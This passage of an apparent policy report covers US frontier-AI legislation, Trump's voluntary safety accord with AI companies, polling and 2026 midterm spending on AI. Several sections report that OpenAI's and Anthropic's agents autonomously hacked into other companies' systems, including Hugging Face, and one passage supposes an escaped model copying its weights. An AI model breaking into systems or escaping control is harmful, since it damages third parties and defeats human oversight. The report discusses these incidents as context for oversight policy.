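The sponsors also changed which companies would face the strictest rules. Continuing assessment by a licensed auditor would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development, measured over three years. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending would have a simpler yearly audit. Counting spending brings in companies that invest heavily before they earn much, which the June draft could have missed. But some companies that would have needed a licensed auditor's assessment twice a year under the June draft would no longer need one.

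The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal possible. The company could demand a hearing and appeal to a federal court. Disobeying an order could cost it $10 million a day.

The administration acted without such a law on June 12, when it used export controls, which restrict what companies may share with foreigners, to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Bullock wrote that Anthropic in practice had to withdraw the model from the public and had no formal process for contesting the decision. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. It would therefore both add to and limit the president's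 power over AI companies, although an administration could still act on other grounds, such as espionage.

The timing also helped the sponsors, because OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the incident in the announcement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire". He conceded that the bill was imperfect but wanted one that this Congress could pass and the president would sign.

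Some critics changed their minds. Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to *What They're Saying*, a collection of comments published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had helped to fight the moratorium, found it "meaningfully better" than the June draft. Trahan's office chose favorable comments, but several of the people it quoted still wanted changes. AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write the most important rules, so overriding state laws immediately could leave companies with neither state nor federal rules for months.

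The revised bill reduced opposition from safety groups but did not end it. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to preemption and complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The June draft had protected employees who reported violations of federal law, though Bullock thought that added little to the protection they already had in California.

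### Bills that ask nothing of the states

Other members of Congress proposed federal rules without seeking to preempt state laws. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the oldest of these proposals, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and assess the risk of dangerous incidents, including loss of control.

There is some logic in choosing the Energy Department. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* pointed out that the department runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and has long experience of national security research. But the article predicted that both industry and civil liberties advocates would question why an energy agency should approve products before release. It also noted that the bill provides for yearly updates to Congress but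 no permanent system for reporting incidents. Testing before release cannot find every danger, so officials would need a way to learn about those it missed.

By September 2026 the administration was already testing some models informally. Hawley welcomed this but told Roll Call that he wanted "a little more process around it" so that the tests would continue (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). A law would matter most if a later administration lost interest or a company refused to take part.

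Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced a bill in response to the Hugging Face break-in. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to turn off a system capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* also describes milder steps regulators could take, such as slowing a model down or limiting who may use it. Companies would have to maintain the technical means to carry out all of these measures, report certain incidents and preserve the evidence, including the model's weights. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost a company $20 million a day.

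A shutdown power is useful only if someone notices the danger in time and the company still controls every copy of the model. The Lieu–Moran bill addresses the first condition through incident reports. The second is harder to meet, because a developer ordered to shut down a model cannot recall weights that a thief, or an escaped model, has already copied elsewhere.

These bills avoid the objection that united governors, attorneys general and safety groups against preemption, but they give the industry nothing it wants. A company facing rules in California, New York and Illinois would have to comply with federal rules as well, and a Republican who favors light regulation would have no reason to vote for them.

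The bills also give overlapping powers to different departments. The Energy Department would test models under one, Homeland Security would order shutdowns under another, and the Commerce Department would do much of both under the FRONTIER Act. Congress could not pass all three unchanged, because the FRONTIER Act allows only the secretary of commerce to stop a model in an emergency.

### Why a coalition that could block could not enact

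In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune was working on another bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They had not released it by mid-September, but aides told Roll Call that it built on an earlier bill on AI innovation and accountability that the two had got through committee in the previous Congress. Thune said, in effect, that they would see whether the new bill got any traction, and his deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, did not see a solution that would reach the floor, even though a bill with the majority leader's name on it should have had the best chance of a vote.

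 Thune's doubt was about timing, "with everything going on right now", less than two months before the midterm elections.

The talks also showed that the moratorium's opponents agreed on little. Ted Cruz was helping with the Thune–Klobuchar bill, and his Commerce Committee would have to approve it. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat and Blackburn's partner in removing the moratorium, was not part of the negotiations. She wanted strong federal standards with independent testing, and opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Thom Tillis thought that the industry should regulate itself first, and that Congress might then turn some of its rules into law.

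In 2025 such differences had not mattered, because a single vote against the moratorium satisfied all its opponents. To pass a law, they would have had to agree on which agency to trust, which companies to cover, what to require and whether to preempt any state laws. The offer of a federal standard in exchange for preemption made agreement harder by dividing people who had been on the same side. Bullock came to support the exchange, while 26 attorneys general asked Congress in September for federal rules with no preemption.

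Party leaders could also keep a bill from coming to a vote. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI companies "can self-police" and that the United States would lose its lead over China if it halted AI development. None of the main bills would have imposed a general halt, but Johnson decides what the House votes on. Members can force a vote without him if 218 of them sign a discharge petition, but Republicans who sign one are openly defying their leader. Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries cited Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI, which helped Trahan but did not commit other Democrats to the bill.

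Trump's opposition raised the number of votes needed further. The White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies when the June draft came out, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and in September the president publicly rejected new guardrails. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators if all vote. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus were in favor, supporters would need 20 Republicans, compared with 13 for a bill the president was willing to sign.

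Trump could have lowered that number as easily as he raised it. Many Republicans who doubted the need for regulation would probably have accepted a bill he endorsed, especially one that also overrode the laws of California and New York. The FRONTIER Act contained much of the single national standard he had demanded since November 2025, but paired it with audits and emergency powers he did not think necessary.

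The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where the moratorium had begun, and to the Science Committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending in September. By early December, Congress had enacted neither it nor any rival bill. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

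## Bannon, Sanders and Trump's accord with AI companies in late 2026

Congress was deadlocked, but Trump could have imposed some safety measures on AI companies without it. Steve Bannon and other allies had asked him to do so in May 2026. In mid-September he dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax". Two weeks later he stood on the White House driveway with the heads of the leading AI companies and announced a safety agreement with them.

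### The industry's warnings and Trump's reply

By early September, roughly 1,300 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers had issued a statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress, according to the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the world's leading developers to slow down together, adopt safety standards and let independent experts audit their frontier models, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had recently expressed similar views.

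They wanted a coordinated slowdown because a company that slows down alone can lose customers and staff to its rivals. They could also point to recent incidents, reported by OpenAI and Anthropic, in which each company's own agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

Trump answered Amodei in a series of Truth Social posts. He accused Amodei of "pretending to be a perfect little angel" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart, (High IQ) President". He argued that restrictions on American companies would benefit only China, and called the protests against data centers a "sick conspiracy". He also claimed that his administration had already stopped "AI people" from "doing bad things", but TechSpot noted that he did not elaborate. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reported that on September 21 he was still mocking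 people who predicted that AI would kill everyone.

His point about China did not quite answer Amodei, who had proposed a slowdown that Chinese developers would join. A better reply would have been that China might refuse. China's Foreign Ministry gave some evidence of this that week when it dismissed the same fears as "fear-mongering".

The deregulation coalition had always said it was protecting American AI companies from heavy-handed government, but Trump was now defending those companies against oversight that several of their chief executives said they wanted.

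House Speaker Mike Johnson, who said in September that AI companies could police themselves, gave reporters another reason for not legislating. He said technological advances had "rendered obsolete" a House task force's December 2024 report on AI, and that consensus was "elusive", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The task force's two leaders, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, had since written new bills on frontier models, and Johnson had not brought either to a vote.

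### The Pro-Human Assembly

On September 15, Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, along with progressives and AI safety advocates. The Future of Life Institute, which had fought the moratorium in 2025, organized the event. It is also behind a declaration that calls for protecting human agency, preventing concentrations of power and holding AI companies accountable (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

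Sanders said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties and called Trump's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing". He urged AI executives to stop funding super PACs that attack candidates who favor serious guardrails. He promised that he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce a bill the following week to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. TechSpot reported that developers who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison.

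Bannon agreed with Sanders about the industry's power. "The American citizens are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore," he said. Their sharpest disagreement was over China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules for American companies.

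These positions are hard to combine. A treaty to pause AI would require each government to monitor the other's developers, and China would have little reason to allow that while the United States was cutting off its chip supply. Bannon could reply that China would be less able to cheat without advanced chips. But his order of priorities also postponed the domestic rules he and Sanders agreed on.

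They also relied on different parts of the government. Sanders's ban would need a law, which under Senate rules meant 60 votes. The treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. Bannon signed a letter in May addressed to the president, who could act without waiting for Congress. That route was much faster, and Bannon had reason to think Trump would listen to people who had helped elect him.

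Acting through the president had its own weaknesses. An executive order cannot create a general licensing system for AI models if no statute allows one, for the same reason that Trump's December 2025 order could not cancel state laws. Trump could use existing statutory powers, as he did in June when he used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5, but Congress had granted those powers for other purposes. A later president could also revoke an order in a day, as Trump had revoked Biden's.

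It also depended on Trump's own view of the danger. Trump claimed that a strong president is the only guardrail AI needs. Bannon's strategy likewise left the decision to the president, but Bannon wanted him to use his power against the companies.

Sanders could not avoid Trump either. Only the president could negotiate the treaty, and Trump could veto the ban.

### The order to say "super intelligence"

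Trump's first formal step was to order federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. He signed the executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on September 29. The new term applies to letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to existing rules, contracts and grants, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

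Trump had suggested the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". Stanciuc found no mention of any other consultation in the order.

The order did not change what AI companies must do. It defines SI the same way federal law already defines AI. Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to advise whether that definition should replace the one in the statute.

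The government's use of the term "SI" made the debate harder to follow. Sanders and many researchers used "superintelligence" only for future systems that surpass people, but federal agencies would now use almost the same word for a spam filter. Anyone drafting a ban like Sanders's would have to explain that it did not cover everything the government calls SI.

In *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, Cash (2026) saw a political meaning in the language. He wrote that people who imagine AI as a superior being instead of a human tool will ask who is fit to govern it, and that Trump seems to believe only he is. Trump's post about a "High IQ" president supports that reading. The order is weaker evidence because it gave him no new power over AI.

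### What the companies promised

The agreement Trump announced the same day is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Stanciuc lists the people who signed it with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Except for Nvidia, these are the companies that California's frontier-model law was expected to cover.

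Duball and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, describe its main promises. The companies agreed to:

- adopt internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended
- give the staff who oversee those controls enough power to keep models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways"
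- work with independent auditors who assess whether the models work as their designers intended
- have an independent committee of the company's board review progress reports on the controls

The second promise responds directly to that summer's break-ins and also addresses a problem inside OpenAI. The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI had ignored cybersecurity concerns its staff raised months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Duball summarizes emails seen by the newspaper in which executives called for faster testing. Giving safety staff more power might have helped, but only if the executives who wanted to go faster had respected that power.

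The White House announced no way to enforce these promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also said it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex, although the agreement's most important promise was to let outsiders examine them.

The accord resembles the rules that Congress imposed on public companies in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other firms. Those companies must also maintain internal controls, hire independent auditors and have a committee of independent directors oversee the audit. But the accord carries no penalties, whereas the 2002 rules are law, a regulator inspects the auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison.

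Every 2026 signatory except xAI had already made similar promises under the voluntary commitments on outside testing, security and other matters that Biden first obtained from AI companies in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang 2025) scored 16 companies on the public evidence that they had kept their word. The average score was 53 percent, and only 17 percent on protecting model weights. A low score means that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept its promises, since it may have done more than it disclosed. Wang recommended clearer commitments and more transparency. A promise of "robust internal controls" is open to the same criticism.

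Zuckerberg told reporters that the new accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. The earlier commitments also offer some support for that view, since Biden followed his agreement within months with binding reporting rules. Trump's accord likewise leaves room for future federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. But Trump had revoked Biden's rules, and in September 2026 he still opposed a federal law.

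Unlike California's law, the accord calls for independent audits. In other respects it is much weaker than the state laws, which carry fines. A company that ignored the accord would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

State law might still make the promises partly enforceable. If a company tells the public it uses independent auditors but doesn't, it may have deceived its customers. Florida was already pursuing that kind of claim against OpenAI. A company could also cite the accord in its defense, as evidence that it already had safeguards, so it is hard to guess which side would benefit more in court.

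Duball reports that a class action in San Francisco accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-fraud law through the Hugging Face breach. The plaintiffs argue that the company is responsible even though its agents acted autonomously. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its share offering that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

### The Super Intelligence Force and the talks with Xi

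At the press conference on September 29, Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety and would soon name someone to lead White House AI policy, a role David Sacks had left in March. On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) described Clayton as taking over Sacks's old title.

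Unlike Sacks, who came from technology investing, Clayton had been a financial regulator. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*). The accord resembles the disclosure and audit rules that the commission enforces for public companies. As intelligence director, Clayton also had access to secret information about AI-assisted hacking and China's progress. He was a plausible choice whether Trump wanted to supervise AI companies more closely or saw AI mainly as a contest with China.

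Trump said the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The inclusion of religious groups could encourage the populists somewhat, since part of Bannon's case against AI is religious. The list omits labor unions, although Bannon began with jobs, and the state officials who had done most of the regulating.

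Consulting these groups does not commit the government to anything. A task force can recommend rules and coordinate agencies, but it cannot license or ban a model unless an agency already has that power. The task force's importance would depend on what Clayton recommended and whether Trump agreed.

In November Trump discussed AI with Xi in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put it in a written statement.

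This fell far short of the treaty Sanders had proposed, which would have paused advanced AI. But it was closer to his approach than to Bannon's, because Trump was negotiating with Beijing about AI instead of trying to "quarantine" it. It also weakened Trump's September argument that restrictions on American companies would benefit only China, which need not be true if China would accept joint guardrails.

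### How far the pressure moved Trump

The populists and the summer's break-ins may have pushed the White House toward oversight. Trump's position on it changed faster than most of his other positions on AI had. In mid-September he said AI needed no guardrail except himself. By early October he had signed a document calling for independent audits, talked about a safety board and put a former financial regulator in charge of AI policy.

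He also had political reasons to act. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and a September 17–20 Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Some Republican candidates who supported Trump had broken with him over data centers. TechSpot reported that Vivek Ramaswamy, running for governor of Ohio, and Mike Rogers, running for the Senate in Michigan, backed efforts to pause construction.

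The other reading is that Trump gave the industry what it most wanted by avoiding binding federal rules. Vice President Vance said on the day of the accord that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). At the same event, Trump repeated his support for building data centers quickly. He answered local opposition by promising that the companies would make "massive contributions to communities", again with no stated penalty if they did not.

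The companies also had unusual access to Trump. The Straits Times noted that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC aligned with him. Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife had given it $25 million. These donations do not prove that Trump wrote the terms to please donors, and Amodei signed the same terms two weeks after Trump mocked him in public.

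The accord's terms are better evidence than the guest list. In their May letter, Bannon and his allies asked for mandatory testing and for government approval before release, and the accord contains neither. It also does nothing about unemployment or the concentration of wealth, and it does not delay domestic rules until China has been cut off. Its main provisions, safety standards and outside audits, are close to what Amodei had requested that month. Trump left out the harder part of Amodei's proposal, a coordinated slowdown that governments would have had to enforce.

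So even where Trump gave ground, he moved toward the safety-minded part of the industry and barely toward the populists. Bannon, who distrusted Amodei as much as Musk and Altman, would hardly have chosen an agreement that let their companies supervise themselves. The populists may have helped make the subject urgent for a Republican president, but the break-ins, the approaching election and the companies' own warnings could explain the timing on their own.

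The second reading therefore fits the evidence better, although the accord gave the coalition no protection from the states. The coalition had wanted freedom from state as well as federal rules, and eight states sued OpenAI two weeks after the accord. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. In the autumn of 2026, most of the liability and regulation came from the states.

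## What polls and the November 2026 elections show about public support

Opponents of the deregulation coalition often said that the public agreed with them. Polls mostly support this claim on AI rules and on data centers, the large buildings full of servers that run AI. But before the November 2026 midterms, very few voters named AI as their most important issue. The elections tested whether politicians could lose votes over their positions on AI, although a Democratic landslide makes the results hard to interpret.

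### What Americans told pollsters

Gallup asked most directly about the choice between safety and speed. In spring 2025, it surveyed more than 3,000 adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technological competition with China. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

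The question is a fairly demanding test of support because it mentions a drawback of the rules, but it omits the drawback the coalition talks about most, losing the lead to China. It also combines AI safety with data security, and people may want their data protected for reasons unrelated to frontier models.

A Pew Research Center survey of about 5,400 adults in August 2024 had found a similar but smaller majority, with 58 percent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI and 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. Neither result measures opposition to preemption, since a voter who wants strict rules might be happy to get them from Congress.

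Opposition to data centers is easier to measure because people can picture one in their own town. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts surveyed 1,000 adults in August 2026 and found that 65 percent opposed building data centers in their communities, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, including the water supply, and 15 percent mentioned their quality of life, including noise.

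Those objections are to the buildings, and a law on frontier models would not address them. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) nevertheless argues that data centers are a proxy for wider fears about AI and jobs because people can fight a construction project more easily than a technology. Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly as many projects as in all of 2025.

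### How wording and sponsors change the answers

Some polls from the same period make AI look popular. In a June 2026 survey of 1,033 registered voters, Narrative Strategies, a communications firm, found that 55 percent had a favorable view of AI and 37 percent an unfavorable one. This is compatible with Gallup's result because people can like AI and still want the government to regulate it.

The Rainey Center, a policy group, got a favorable answer about data centers by describing a plan first. It told voters that President Trump had announced a pledge requiring technology companies to build their own power plants "so that local residents' electricity prices are not affected". Fifty-six percent supported the pledge and 14 percent opposed it. Because the pollster presented the promised effect on prices as a fact, respondents were judging a data center that would not raise their bills, an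 assurance the University of Massachusetts respondents did not have.

Opinions of data centers also shifted in a Politico poll when the question linked the projects to Trump (Plautz and Marshall, 2026, *What do people know about data centers?*).

A sponsor can also choose a question that almost nobody would answer unfavorably. In December 2025 the Alliance for American Manufacturing commissioned a Morning Consult survey of 1,800 registered voters. The survey, *Voter Attitudes on AI Headed into 2026* (2025), found that 73 percent thought data center projects should maximize job growth by using American-made materials. The result is weak evidence of whether those voters wanted the projects.

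The party differences in four of these surveys, in percent, show how much depends on the question:

| Position | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI safety rules even if development slows (2025) | 80 | 88 | 79 | 79 |
| Oppose a data center in their community (August 2026) | 65 | 76 | 67 | 52 |
| View AI favorably (June 2026) | 55 | 53 | 53 | 58 |
| Support Trump's pledge on data centers' electricity | 56 | 46 | 55 | 65 |

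Republicans were nearly as supportive of safety rules as Democrats when the question named no politician. Republican support exceeded Democratic support by the most when the question named Trump. The June figure for independents is the least reliable in the table because it comes from 118 people and could easily be wrong by nine points.

These results help explain why Hawley and DeSantis could oppose the coalition without losing their voters. They do not show that those voters would choose AI rules over loyalty to Trump, because none of the four questions included that choice.

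### Wide support and low priority

The coalition's best answer to such polls was that AI rarely decides how people vote. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, collected the evidence a few days before the midterms. When The New York Times and Siena let voters name any issue as the most important to their vote, fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers, which tied for 19th place. The economy came first with 22 percent. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent chose AI as the country's most important problem.

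An NBC News poll in October likewise found that 3 percent considered AI data centers the most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). But Gage reports that 56 percent of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centers a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote.

A voter can name only one most important issue but can call the economy, health care and data centers all major factors. Mentioning a subject in a question also reminds people of it, while an open question records only what comes to mind unprompted. The exit poll is therefore good evidence that many voters cared about the subject but poor evidence that it changed their choice.

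The exit poll result is even weaker evidence of support for safety rules. Reason describes the question as being about AI data centers, not AI and data centers, and a voter angry about electricity bills could have given the same answer as one afraid of losing control of AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reported that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters. The networks have usually shared a single exit poll, so the two reports may rest on the same interviews.

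Campaigns treated AI and data centers as issues that mattered. Hashim and colleagues found that the Democratic House campaign committee's suggested messages mentioned AI or data centers for almost half of the key battleground races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among subjects in Democratic advertising, ahead of crime. One advertisement in Montana showed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction. A super PAC allied with Trump attacked Democrats for their own ties to data centers.

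A small group of committed voters can also decide a close race, as Brad Carson, who leads the Public First network of super PACs and Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued before the election. Hashim and colleagues noted that gun safety and abortion have influenced elections even though they, too, have seldom been top issues for most voters. The comparison is optimistic for 2026 because the movements behind those issues had spent decades finding and organizing their supporters.

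### Four groups that spent money on AI

The largest industry network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and supports light regulation and preemption. Gage lists gifts of $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, and $25 million from Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna. Brookings gives reported figures of $50 million from a16z and $50 million from Brockman. The network has one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission.

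Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method: raise a very large sum, use it to punish candidates who favor regulation, and reward friends in both parties. If it works, the group won't need to spend much in later races, because politicians will avoid provoking it.

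Public First wants binding rules for frontier developers. It also has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the network. Anthropic stipulated that its donations could not pay for election spending. The condition may matter less than it appears to, because the nonprofit could cover other costs with Anthropic's money and spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

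Gage classes the other two groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, as AI populists, who object mainly to who controls AI. Guardrails Alliance draws on employees of AI companies, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Gage says the two groups' money comes from technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Both mainly attack candidates, and Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make the industry's money "politically toxic".

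That aim resembles Steve Bannon's complaint about oligarchs, but the populist right had no AI super PAC of its own. Its voters turned against data centers, and both Leading the Future and Public First courted its candidates. However, the organized funding on the populist side came from people close to the Democratic Party.

### Why the published totals differ

The published totals for this spending range from about $50 million to $250 million, mostly because they cover different groups and periods.

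The highest figure, $250 million, combines cryptocurrency and AI (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). A later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), put the cryptocurrency share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a similar figure from White's tracker, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

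Gage's total, from a different tracker, is $72.3 million. The industry side spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that favor stricter rules spent more, $44.4 million, contrary to the usual picture of the contest. Gage's figure is a day more recent than Stan's but lower, so the two trackers probably count different groups or kinds of spending. Estimates vary even for a single candidate. Those of industry support for Darline Graham, a Republican who ran for the Senate in South Carolina, range from $3.2 million in federal records to $4.8 million in press reports.

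The lowest total, Sledge's $50.7 million, covers only the primaries and only the Leading the Future and Public First networks.

Two figures for where the money went also seem to conflict. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White wrote that nearly three-quarters of the money went to competitive races, but that figure includes competitive primaries and spending by the cryptocurrency industry, which put $64 million into the Ohio Senate race alone.

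Leading the Future's money is harder to account for. The group started with around $100 million and ended with just over $20 million, Stan reported, but Gage's count of the industry's spending on candidates accounts for only $27.9 million of the difference. Such counts cover advertising for or against particular candidates but leave out staff costs and general issue advertising, which Leading the Future's nonprofit did a lot of in 2025. Some of the announced money may also have been pledges that donors had not yet paid.

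### The Alex Bores primary

The most expensive AI contest was a Democratic primary in June 2026 for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future had organized to defeat candidates like Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act. It spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him, according to Stan. Sledge's total for the two networks is slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 percent of everything they spent on primaries.

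Bores, an author of a frontier-model law, finished second to Micah Lasher, a Democrat who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress, but the seat still went to someone who wanted AI rules. Other state legislators might take Bores's defeat as a warning, or they might equally notice that Lasher won with a similar position on AI.

The result is also weak evidence of what either network's money could do. Bores lost even though his supporters outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, so spending alone does not explain the outcome. Local issues and loyalties also affect primaries, and voters who disliked outside money had reason to dislike both networks.

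Sledge argues that the backlash over this race and over data centers drove the industry away from contested seats. Stan reported that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Backing likely winners can earn new members' gratitude and raises a super PAC's success rate, but it gives opponents little reason to fear the group. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

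### How the groups' candidates did in November

By Gage's count, Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races, and it lost all of them. Darline Graham lost the Senate race in South Carolina to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Two Republican House candidates, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost.

This record depends on which races count as bets. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, treats South Carolina as the only competitive race the network entered, and White's figures show that the network spent its $509,000 for Buckhout on her primary, which she won. The network could also point to Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat it supported, whose seat Gage does not list among the safe ones. Still, Leading the Future had promised to make politicians afraid to oppose the industry, and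 it finished the general election without a clear example.

A smaller conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, did no better with four Republican Senate candidates, all of whom lost. White reported that the group spent about $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine, $171,000 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa and $81,000 on Roger Marshall in Kansas. The Kansas advertisement promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit".

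Public First's Democratic candidates did better than its Republican ones. Gage lists four of its Democrats who won House seats, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier-model law. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel unseated Representative Gabe Evans, who had asked the Commerce Department to examine the state's AI law. Public First spent $600,000 against Evans. Four of its Republican House candidates lost. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won, but Public First had spent only $263,000 on him, in his primary, while Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his general-election opponent.

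Every candidate whom Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance targeted in November lost. Gage reports this as 11 for 11, but both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the total is ten people. Nine were Republicans. The tenth was Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from California, where two Democrats can face each other in November.

### The vote against data centers

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local ballot measures related to data centers, and the side that wanted restrictions won 40. Gage reported that almost 20 were in Ohio and that the industry's one victory was in Harwood, North Dakota. The day after the election, Reason counted two industry victories.

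The measures varied widely. One Maine measure imposed a 180-day moratorium, while Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Voters in Perry, Ohio, chose financial and operating conditions for companies that want tax breaks. The list also includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage.

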